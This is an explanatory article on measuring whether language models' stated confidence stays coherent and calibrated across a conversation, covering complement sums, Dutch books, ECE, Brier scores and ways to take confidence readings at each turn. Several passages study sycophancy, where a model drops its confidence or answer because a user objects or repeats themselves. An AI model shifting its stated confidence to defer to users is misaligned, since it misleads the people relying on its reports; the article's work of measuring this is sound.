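# Measuring and improving the consistency of language models' stated confidence across a conversation

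## What consistent confidence means in a conversation

A language model that answers a question can also report how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure". People use these reports to decide which answers to check, and a program may accept answers with confidence above 90% and send the rest to a human reviewer. Most research on these reports has looked at one question and one answer at a time. In a conversation, the model reports its confidence repeatedly, so the reports can also contradict each other or change for no good reason.

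Suppose a user asks a model whether Lake Baikal holds more water than the five Great Lakes of North America together. The model answers yes, with 80% confidence. The user then asks whether the Great Lakes together hold at least as much water as Baikal, and the model answers yes, with 70% confidence. If the first claim is A, the second is not-A, so exactly one of them is true. The user gave no new information about the lakes between the two questions, yet the model's probability for A fell from 80% to an implied 30%.

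This exchange is invented, and its contradiction is cruder than what current models usually produce when someone asks both questions outright. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that they passed almost all simple checks of this kind; the failures came on harder sets of questions. But Potash sent each question as a separate prompt, outside any conversation, and a small mismatch in stated confidence is still a contradiction.

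A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. At turn t, the model answers from the conversation history, which *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as all earlier messages and replies plus the newest message. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. Researchers also compute confidence from the model's internal word probabilities or from the agreement among repeated answers, and the same standards apply to those figures.

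Before comparing turns, a tester has to convert the model's confidence in each answer into a probability that the underlying claim is true, because the rules of probability apply to claims. If the model is 80% confident in answering "no" to whether claim A is true, its probability for A is 20%.

### Three demands

The first requirement is coherence, which means that probabilities given on the same information must together obey the rules of probability. Confidence in a claim plus confidence in its negation (the complement sum) should equal 1. In the Baikal exchange it is 1.5, an error that can be seen without knowing anything about lakes.

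If the model's probability for a claim changes between turns, consistency also requires that new information explain the change.

The third is calibration, which depends on whether the answers are correct. Of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Zhang and colleagues require this at each turn separately, because a model could be well calibrated on its first answers but badly calibrated on those it gives after a user argues back.

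The condition "on the same information" is hard to meet in a conversation because every turn adds text. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) notes that two probabilities for one event can differ without contradiction if they rest on different information. A model that gave 80% to A and later 70% to not-A might have learned something in between. In the Baikal case it did not. One can describe that failure as an incoherent pair, if the two questions count as resting on the same information, or as an unexplained fall of 50 points in the probability of A, if they count as two moments. To test coherence alone, a tester can ask about A and not-A in two separate copies of the same conversation, so that the model never sees one answer while giving the other.

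In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude that a language model trained only to predict text does not have to be coherent. Such a model learns from text that contradicts itself, so coherence would work against the aim of its training. But they conclude that coherence can be required of a model that developers have further trained to be truthful, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. A tester does not have to settle whether a model should be coherent, because incoherent confidence readings cannot be used as probabilities either way. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that such readings can result from incoherence in the model's underlying beliefs or from a method that does not measure those beliefs faithfully.

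### Which changes are legitimate

The usual standard for change is Bayes' rule. After learning E, the new probability of A should be the old probability of A given E:

new P(A) = P(A and E) / P(E)

The rule is easier to use with odds. The new odds on A are the old odds multiplied by the chance of seeing E if A is true, divided by the chance of seeing E if A is false. At 80% the odds on A are 4 to 1, and at 30% they are 3 to 7. To justify that fall, the second message would have to be about 9.3 times as likely if A is false as if A is true. A table of lake volumes could be strong enough evidence. A question that merely reverses the claim is about equally likely either way, so the probability should stay near 80%.

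Objections from the user are the difficult case. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring excessive deference to users, treats a user's stated belief as evidence, so a model can be right to change its confidence somewhat after an objection. If users object twice as often when the model is wrong as when it is right, an objection should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 67%, not to 30%. Nobody knows the true ratio for an anonymous user, so an experimenter has to specify how reliable the speaker is or, as *BASIL* does, compare the shift with the one that follows when a third party holds the same belief.

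Facts, documents, search results and good arguments can justify a change in a model's stated confidence, but repetition, an annoyed tone and the length of the conversation cannot. To test for the effect of length, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, replace a useful hint with a placebo, an exchange in which one side asks whether this is a valid hint and the other answers yes. If confidence rises after the placebo, something other than information caused the rise. By their standard, confidence should also typically rise from turn to turn, which suits their dialogues because each clue narrows the set of possible answers. This would be a bad rule for conversation in general, where evidence can also count against the model's answer.

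Reasoning is a less clear-cut case. A model that works through a calculation between two answers and finds a mistake has received no new facts, but it has a new argument, so it would be unreasonable to hold it to its first figure. In the Baikal exchange, the reversal could be justified if the model had compared the two volumes in writing, but not if it just gave a second answer.

Whether a change was justified depends on the evidence the model had at the time. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) stress this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. A model that abandons a wrong answer because the user repeated "no, I don't think so" has still updated badly, even though a score based on accuracy would reward the change.

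Bayes' rule also implies the martingale property, which means that a model's present probability must equal the average of its possible probabilities after the next message, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

The commonest measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts N answers into groups by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

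ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k. Take 100 answers, of which 60 carry 90% confidence and 40 carry 60%. If 48 of the 60 are right (80%) and 26 of the 40 are right (65%), the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

Pooling the turns of a conversation can completely hide calibration errors. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer. It gets 90 of 100 answers right at the first turn and 70 of 100 right at the second, after the user pushes back. The pooled accuracy is 80% and the pooled ECE is zero, although the model's confidence was off by 10 points at each turn. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore compute the error separately for each turn.

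The Brier score works answer by answer and needs no groups. With cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and zᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. It rewards both calibration and giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the second of these. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

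### The two-ticket Dutch book

The classic argument for coherence uses bets to show what is wrong with the Baikal answers as a pair, which none of these scores does. If a probability is treated as a fair price, a model with 80% confidence in A should be willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true. With 70% confidence in not-A, it should also be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if A is false. It would then have paid 1.50 dollars for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay, so it would lose 50 cents whether or not A is true.

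| | Ticket on A (cost 0.80) | Ticket on not-A (cost 0.70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +0.20 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| A is false | −0.80 | +0.30 | −0.50 |

The model loses 50 cents whatever the truth about the lakes. Each bet is fair by the model's own probabilities, but together they guarantee a loss. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. If the two confidences summed to less than 1, the opponent would buy the tickets from the model instead of selling them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this theorem to test language models without answer keys.

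The Dutch book argument has well-known weak points, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses at length. An agent can refuse to bet. It may never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit it, and an opponent who took the other side of the same bets would give it a certain gain. The more defensible reading treats the loss as a symptom of pricing the same bet differently depending on its wording. This defect has practical effects when a model is part of a larger system. If the model gives both a claim and its negation more than 60%, a program that stores every claim above 60% as established would store both that Baikal holds more water and that it does not. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, similarly warn that when a model assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, what the system does next depends on whether someone phrased the question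 positively or negatively.

If the model had read a table of lake volumes between buying the two tickets, its loss would show only that it had changed its mind. The Encyclopedia does not treat differing confidence at different times as the same kind of defect as differing confidence at one time. In the Baikal exchange, the loss counts against the model because it received no relevant information between the two sales.

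The Brier score leads to the same conclusion without bets. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) proves a general theorem linking a forecast's coherence to whether a rival forecast can beat it. For example, lowering the model's 0.80 and 0.70 by 0.25 each removes the excess of 0.50 and gives 0.55 and 0.45. The summed squared error then falls from 0.53 to 0.405 if A is true, and from 0.73 to 0.605 if A is false. The error falls by 0.125 either way, so someone can improve the forecast without knowing whether A is true.

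### Why calibration does not secure coherence

A model can be perfectly calibrated on the answers it gives and still be open to a Dutch book on every question. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in everything has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into one group whose confidence equals its accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and its Brier score is 0.21. Matta and colleagues use a constant predictor of this kind to show that a perfect calibration score guarantees little. When asked for its confidence in a claim and then in the claim's negation, the same model gives 70% both times, so the complement sum is 1.4 instead of 1.

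Putting both members of every pair into the test set helps with this. Exactly half the statements are then true, so a model that gives 70% to all of them has an ECE of 20 points. More generally, if confidence matches accuracy in every group, the confidences across the whole set must add up to the number of true statements, which is one per pair. The average complement sum must therefore be 1.

It does not force any particular sum to be 1. Consider 40 pairs:

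- In 10 pairs the model gives 70% to the claim and 70% to its negation.
- In another 10 it gives 30% to both.
- In the remaining 20 it gives 70% to one side and 30% to the other, and the side with 70% is true in 18 of them.

The model gives 40 statements a confidence of 70%, and 10 + 18 = 28 of them (70%) are true. It gives another 40 a confidence of 30%, and 10 + 2 = 12 of them (30%) are true. The ECE is therefore 0 and the average complement sum is 1, but in half the pairs the sum differs from 1 by 0.4.

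Real models show a milder version of this cancelling. Li and colleagues collected the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, stated for 480 statements and their negations. Each pair's probabilities summed to 1.054 on average, but the average absolute difference from 1 was 0.122. Reporting only the first figure would understate the model's incoherence by more than half.

Coherence does not guarantee calibration either. A model that gives 90% to a series of false claims and 10% to their negations is coherent on every pair, but it is confident in claims that are false. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster *expects* to be well calibrated, but that expectation is based on the forecaster's own probabilities, which may not match how often the claims turn out to be true.

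## How to take a confidence reading at a given turn

Calibration and coherence scores are computed from probabilities, which a tester can get from the model in four common ways. The tester can ask for a number (stated confidence), compute one from the probabilities of the words in the answer (token-probability confidence), ask whether the answer is true and read off the probability of "true" (P(True)), or repeat the question and count how often the same answer comes back (sampling agreement). These methods often give different readings for the same answer, so a tester who switches methods between turns may mistake the resulting difference for a change in the model's confidence.

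### The four readings

To measure stated confidence, the tester asks the model how confident it is. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt that requests the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses one that shows the model an answer it gave earlier and has it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Either prompt works with any model that returns text.

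Sometimes the reply contains no readable number, and how often this happens can depend heavily on the prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of cases with a paraphrased task prompt on one sentiment dataset. Under three other prompts, it reached 80% in most tests. Dropping the unreadable replies can bias the score. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), this removed 18.8% of right answers but only 10.1% of wrong ones.

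Token-probability confidence is usually the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words):

confidence = exp[ (1/n) × Σᵢ log p(tᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i given all the text before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6. Taking the mean stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The reading needs no extra output, but the provider has to return log-probabilities, and several commercial APIs do not. It also measures how predictable the wording was, which differs somewhat from how likely the answer is to be right. If a correct answer has three natural phrasings, its probability is split among them.

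When the answer is a single label such as "yes", the tester also has to decide whether to divide its probability by the total for all valid labels. Suppose "yes" has 0.30, "no" has 0.10, and the remaining 0.60 goes to other openings such as "Well". The raw reading is 0.30 and the normalised reading is 0.75. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed ECE by 0.149 on average across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and in the most extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066.

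P(True) requires a separate call. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave the model its answer and a forced choice between A (true) and B (false), then took the probability of A. This also requires log-probabilities, but it is convenient because the tester can ask about any claim, including one the model never made. In a related probe, P(Sufficient), the tester asks the model whether the conversation so far contains enough information to settle the answer. Without log-probabilities, a tester can ask the model to write P(True) as a number, as Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, but that is stated confidence collected in a later call.

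Sampling agreement needs only the model's text output. The tester draws K further answers and computes the share that match the one under test, so with K = 3 the reading can take only four values. Meyer and colleagues compared agreement with stated confidence on 99 trivia questions, using Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Agreement separated right from wrong answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.77 for DeepSeek, against 0.94 and 0.96 for stated confidence. These figures are rough, since Sonnet made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine. Agreement did worse because all three further samples repeated the error in two of Sonnet's eight cases and four of DeepSeek's nine. In a conversation, the samples should start from the history just before the answer, so that the model can't copy the answer it has already given.

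| Reading | Access | Cost (answer alone = 1) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 1.7 | Few distinct values; depends on wording |
| Token-probability confidence | Log-probabilities | 1.0 | Depends on the preceding text; rises with repetition |
| P(True) | Log-probabilities | One more short call | Can rank answers well while its level is far from accuracy |
| Sampling agreement | Text | 4.0 with four samples | Repeats the model's settled errors |

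The token counts come from *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), which used short classification tasks. Separate calls use relatively more tokens in a long conversation, because each additional call has to process the history again.

### Where to ask

Asking for confidence in the same reply as the answer takes little extra compute and makes clear which answer the number refers to, but the request may change the answer. When Cacioli put a ten-class confidence instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the question), accuracy fell from 59–76% to 0.2–4.2% in five of seven models. The instruction referred to "the answer above" before there was one and forbade reasoning or explanation, so the models may have returned a confidence class instead of an answer.

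Asking in a follow-up turn avoids this because the answer is already complete, but the confidence question and the number then stay in the history. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so a "90%" from two turns ago can make another "90%" more likely whether or not the evidence still supports it. This anchoring can make a model look more consistent than it is. If the history shows that the model gave a claim 80%, it can get 20% for the negation by subtraction, and the two will add up to exactly 100%. A tester can measure the anchoring by planting an earlier confidence of 60% in some copies of a conversation and 95% in others, then comparing the later readings. The confidence question may also read as a hint of doubt, which could change the next answer.

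A fresh conversation that contains only the question and the answer has no anchor, but it also lacks the information from earlier turns, so it gives a baseline rather than a reading at turn t. The tester should paste in the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Kim and Kang found that giving a model its own answer again changed its stated confidence by at most 0.022 on average in any setting, whereas stated confidence differed by 0.114 between two correct forms of the same answer.

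For most tests of a conversation, the best place to ask is a copy that the tester then throws away:

1. Save the history after the model's reply at turn t.
2. Add the confidence question to a copy of that history and record the number.
3. Delete the copy and continue to turn t+1 from the saved history.

Asking for the model's confidence on a side branch at turn t gives it all the evidence up to that turn and keeps both the question and the number out of the main conversation. With an API that takes the whole history with each request, each reading takes one extra request. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) describes the same operation for programmers who want to explore alternatives and then return to the main thread. In its test conversations, branching reduced the average context from 31 messages to 13.

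If a product prints a confidence with every reply, the model's context will include its earlier numbers in real use too. The tester should therefore leave those numbers in the conversation and compare the resulting readings with those taken in discarded copies.

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that a model doesn't invent its confidence on the spot when asked, which makes asking after the answer more attractive. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, and studied the line break directly after the answer, which the model processes before the request for confidence. When they replaced the model's internal activations at that line break in a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. They also swapped activations between answers of similar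 confidence to measure how much disturbance the swapping itself caused.

They also blocked connections inside the model, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the path from the line break to the place where the model writes its rating changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking the path from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control. So when later asked for a rating, the model seems mostly to retrieve a judgment that formed along with the answer. These tests used single questions, though, and a judgment formed at turn 2 might not last ten more turns, which is another reason to take the reading straight after the reply.

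### How far stated and token-probability confidence agree

Token probabilities and stated confidence agree only weakly for individual answers. In the Gemma experiments, the mean log-probability of the answer tokens explained 4.9% of the variance in the confidence stated in the same run (a correlation of 0.23). It explained 8.4% of the variance in ratings from another run, in which the model received its own answer back (a correlation of 0.29). Six different summaries of the token probabilities together explained 10%.

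Noise in the ratings accounts for little of this. Ratings of the same answers in the two runs correlated at 0.63. If that is the reliability of one rating, even a perfect measure of what the ratings have in common would correlate at only √0.63 ≈ 0.79 with a single rating. Correcting for this raises the correlation of 0.29 to about 0.37, or 13% of the variance. The differences between the two runs are probably not all noise, since the confidence instructions came at the start of the prompt in one run and after the answer in the other.

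*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between the two readings for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 in models of the GPT-3.5 era, which could choose only between "certain" and "uncertain". When they sorted the answers into ten groups by token probability and compared group averages, six of eight correlations were 0.75 or higher. The two readings tend to agree on which groups of answers are doubtful, but a test that follows one answer through a conversation needs them to agree on that answer.

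On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the stated confidence of five small open models was 25 to 60 points higher than their token-probability confidence. The models answered only 16–29% of the questions correctly.

Different confidence readings can move in opposite directions during a conversation. Tran took several readings from the same dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, on 200 trivia questions. The model answered 59.5% correctly at the first turn. The table shows the average change in each reading after the user's second message.

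| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token-probability confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

The first row contains no new evidence, so a good reading should hardly change. Token-probability confidence rose, plausibly because an answer already in the conversation is easy to predict the second time, while stated confidence fell. The consistent fall in stated confidence was specific to Qwen2.5-7B (it rose in Microsoft's Phi-4), but the two readings also disagreed in the other models Tran checked.

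The measured effect of a user's message on calibration also depends on which confidence reading is used. After the user named a wrong answer, expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence, worsened from 0.23 to 0.41 for token-probability confidence, and stayed near 0.2 for P(True). The apparent improvement is misleading, because stated confidence averaged about 30 points below accuracy both before and after the message.

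### Why the protocol can decide which reading looks better

Kim and Kang isolated the effect of the measuring procedure by holding everything else fixed. They collected answers and stated confidences from five open models of 7–9 billion parameters on four datasets, which makes 20 settings. Then they computed the token-probability confidence of those same answers twice: once after the bare question, and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer. (They tried intermediate contexts as well.)

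The average token-probability confidence rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the full prompt. The gap in ECE between the two kinds of reading changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original gap of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 settings, the kind of reading that was better calibrated switched.

Token-probability confidence was mostly too low after the bare question and always too high after the full prompt. Which error is larger depends on how often the model is right. If a model is right 80% of the time, a confidence of 0.73 is much closer to its accuracy than 0.15 is, but if it is right 30% of the time, 0.15 is closer.

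Adjusting the level would not remove the problem, because the ranking of the answers changed too. On average, the AUROC of token-probability confidence rose from 0.568 when the tester scored answers after the bare question to 0.757 when the tester used the prompt that produced them. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so the choice of prompt determined which measure did better. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to give a short answer, with no mention of confidence, was enough to erase the advantage of stated confidence.

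Kim and Kang did not test multi-turn dialogue, but their advice to score an answer in the context where the model will use it applies there too. For an answer at turn 4, that context is the conversation up to turn 4. Scoring that answer after only the original question, or scoring a turn-2 answer after the text of turn 5, does not measure the model's confidence at the turn where the answer appears.

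### Saturation and how to get around it

Stated confidences also tend to cluster at a few values, usually near 100%. Cacioli asked seven open models of 3–9 billion parameters for a percentage after each trivia answer, and on average 91.7% of the replies were at 95% or above. Reports from newer and larger models are only a little more spread out. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

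The prompt also affects stated confidence. Qwen2.5-7B was among the models that stated at least 95% confidence most of the time in Cacioli's study, but it averaged 28% at the first turn of Tran's dialogues, which used questions from the same collection.

Saturation is especially a problem when comparing confidence across turns. A model that writes 95% three times in a row may have held steady, or its confidence may have dropped by less than the gap between the numbers it favours. A 0–20 scale helps somewhat. For every model Dai and Wang tested, confidence stated on that scale separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated on a 0–100 scale, after adjustment for task difficulty, though GPT-5.2 gained little. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not help, because the models stayed near the top.

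If log-probabilities are available, the tester can recover finer differences from the digits the model nearly wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the possible digits in each position:

confidence in % = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose a model writes "95" at two successive turns. At the earlier turn, its probabilities for the tens digit are 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7, which contribute 63 + 16 + 7 = 86. Its probabilities for the units digit are 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0, which contribute 4. The reading is the sum, 90%. At the later turn, the units digit has the same probabilities, but the tens digit has 0.5 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.3 for 6, which contribute 45 + 16 + 18 = 79. The reading is now 83%, seven points lower, even though the model wrote "95" both times.

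The formula is approximate because the model generates the units digit after the tens digit, so the available units probabilities apply only to the tens digit it actually wrote. The error is small because the tens digit counts ten times as much as the units digit. The method also requires a model that writes each digit as a separate token, and "100" needs special handling. A 0–9 scale avoids both the approximation and the special case of "100".

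With Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets, averaging raised the number of distinct confidence values per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630 without using more tokens. Calibration hardly changed, with an ECE of 0.234 against 0.235, and AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The method can therefore detect smaller differences in confidence, but it doesn't correct overconfidence. Without log-probabilities, the tester can average several sampled confidences, which took 6.8 times as many tokens as the bare answer when Merdjanovska and colleagues used four samples.

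### Whether models use their confidence

A confidence reading is more useful if it reflects something that affects what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this by recording confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asking the same questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its token-probability confidence from the first round, corrected for overconfidence, predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

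To test whether confidence-related activations affect how often Gemma 3 27B abstains, researchers subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions. While the model worked on new questions, they added this difference to its activations to raise confidence or subtracted it to lower confidence. The model abstained on 28.2% of the new questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

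This is good evidence that an internal signal drives the decision, but the signal may include more than confidence. The researchers sorted questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added could also contain a direct preference for or against abstaining. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to probability moving between the answers and the abstention option.

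Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token-probability confidence, although it was worse than token-probability confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It therefore carries some information about behaviour that token probabilities lack. This does not guarantee that a model will act on its confidence when a user argues with it.

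When the experiment's prompt included an instruction to abstain below a given level of confidence, GPT-4o's probabilities already reflected that instruction. A tester who wants to know how a model applies a threshold should therefore take the reading first, using a copy of the prompt that omits the threshold.

### Choosing a reading and checking its noise

The best method depends on how the reading will be used. If people or a program will act on the number the model writes, the tester should test that number, using the product's own prompt. If the question is whether a model's probabilities for a claim are consistent across turns, and log-probabilities are available, P(True) measured in a discarded copy of the conversation is a reasonable default. In Tran's dialogues, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.85 before the user pressed a wrong answer and 0.86 afterwards, while the AUROC of token-probability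 confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.63. That comparison covers only one older model and one dataset, so it is worth repeating on a small sample of the tester's own conversations. Without log-probabilities, stated confidence on a 0–20 scale is the practical choice.

Token-probability confidence is suitable for deciding what to do with an answer the model has just produced, but it rises with repetition, so it is a poor basis for comparing turns. Sampling agreement is best used as an additional check. Disagreement among the samples is a reason to check the answer, but the answer can still be wrong when they all agree.

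Researchers should check the raw confidence numbers from a pilot run before computing any score. Cacioli rejects a reading if it takes fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of the numbers fall on the same side of 50%. A strong model answering easy questions could exceed the 95% limit because its high confidence is justified, so the pilot needs enough questions that the model gets wrong.

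The tester also needs to know how much the reading varies when only the phrasing of the confidence question changes. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, including one that asked for the probability of being wrong. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4–9% of answers. In a conversation, a tester could easily mistake a shift of that size for a response to the user.

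The remedy is to ask in several wordings at each turn, each in its own discarded copy of the conversation, and to use the same wordings every time. Suppose three wordings give 84%, 90% and 78% at one turn and 80%, 87% and 73% at the next. The average falls from 84% to 80%. Although that drop is smaller than the 12-point spread between wordings at the first turn, confidence fell under every wording, by 4, 3 and 5 points, so the drop is probably not an accident of phrasing. If the changes had been −12, +6 and −6, the average would also have fallen by 4 points, but the tester would have little reason to believe the drop was real. The tester can later use the same readings to correct coherence scores for wording noise.

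## Testing confidence in an answer, its negation and its rivals

The smallest test of coherence takes two readings, one for a claim and one for its negation, and needs no answer key. At a given turn of a conversation, the tester can run it like this:

1. Write the claim so that it is definitely true or false, with any date or place fixed, and write a negation that is true in exactly the remaining cases.
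2. Make two throwaway copies of the conversation up to that turn. Ask for the probability of the claim in one and the probability of the negation in the other.
3. Add the two probabilities and record how far the complement sum is from 1.
4. Ask both questions again, first unchanged and then in a paraphrase, to see how much the readings move when nothing of substance has changed.

Li and colleagues asked whether it is true that a label is X, and whether it is true that the label is not X. They avoided "Is the label not X?" because English speakers often use negative questions to suggest an answer. Andrews adds that the model should keep one role throughout, since it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree across roles.

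The repeated questions give a noise floor, which is the error that a coherent but slightly unsteady model would show. With s₁ and s₂ for the two readings of the claim, and n₁ and n₂ for those of the negation,

noise floor = average of |(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

Suppose a model gives a claim 80% confidence the first time it is asked and 78% the second time, and gives the claim's negation 30% and then 31%. The two first answers add up to 110%, which is 10 points too high. The noise floor estimated from the repeats is only 0.7 points, so variation between repeats can't explain the excess.

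Averaging repeated answers before adding them can hide errors in the single answers that users see. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give the example of a model that rates a claim and its negation independently, giving each 20% half the time and 80% the other half. Its average complement sum is exactly 1, but the sum for a single pair of answers is off by 30 percentage points on average.

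The same procedure works for a list of mutually exclusive answers, with each answer tested in its own copy. If the list covers every possibility, the probabilities should sum to 1. If the right answer may be missing, the sum can be less than 1 but should not exceed 1.

A complete list can also show whether an error comes mainly from plain statements or from negations, which a complement sum alone cannot. Li and colleagues used sets of three labels, exactly one of which applied. Coherent probabilities must then average 1/3 for the three plain statements and 2/3 for their negations, whichever label is correct. Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities were 0.9 points too high on plain statements and 4.6 points too high on negations, so most of its excess came from the negations. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, showed the reverse. Its probabilities for plain statements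 were 4.7 points too high, and those for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average.

### Faults in the questions

A complement sum is meaningful only if the second claim is the exact negation of the first. "Baikal holds more water" and "Baikal holds less water" leave out a tie, and "everyone agreed" and "nobody agreed" leave out most of the possible cases. Two claims also fail to be exact negations if they differ in tense or modality. Imel and Qi rewrote 48 real fact-checking claims as negations and acknowledge that some pairs differ in this way, so they also built 24 small artificial worlds with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and described both outcomes without the word "not".

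A model's confidence in rival answers can legitimately total more than 1 when the answers overlap. For example, "1958" and "the late 1950s" can both be right. Two spellings of one answer would also count it twice. Matta and colleagues first merge equivalent answers and average the confidence within each group.

A model may also misread the negation itself, but this was not the main problem for Qwen3.8-27B in Li and colleagues' test. Two of the labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already meant that something was false, so their negations were double negatives. Removing those labels raised the average error in the model's token-probability readings from 0.293 to 0.385. Replacing "not X" with "either Y or Z" also raised the error, to 0.343 on all labels. According to the token-probability readings, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

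In three small open models of 3–4 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), Imel and Qi found that the complement error was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a paraphrase. Much of Jev's error, however, may be sensitivity to wording in general. Its average complement error was 0.064, five times its noise floor, but its confidence in "not X" and in "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060, although both described the same event.

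Passing the test is not evidence of knowledge. If a model gives 50% to everything, its confidence in an answer and in the answer's negation add up to exactly 100%. A model that answers close to 0% or 100% will also get a total near 100% unless it contradicts itself outright.

### Separate copies or successive turns

A model asked for its confidence in an answer, and on the next turn for its confidence in the negation, can simply subtract its first number from 100%. Asking the two questions in separate copies of the conversation prevents this. Published tests of whether the two numbers add up to 100% mostly use separate conversations or put related questions into one prompt. There seems to be no published measurement of the sum when the questions are asked on successive turns and the first number stays in the history.

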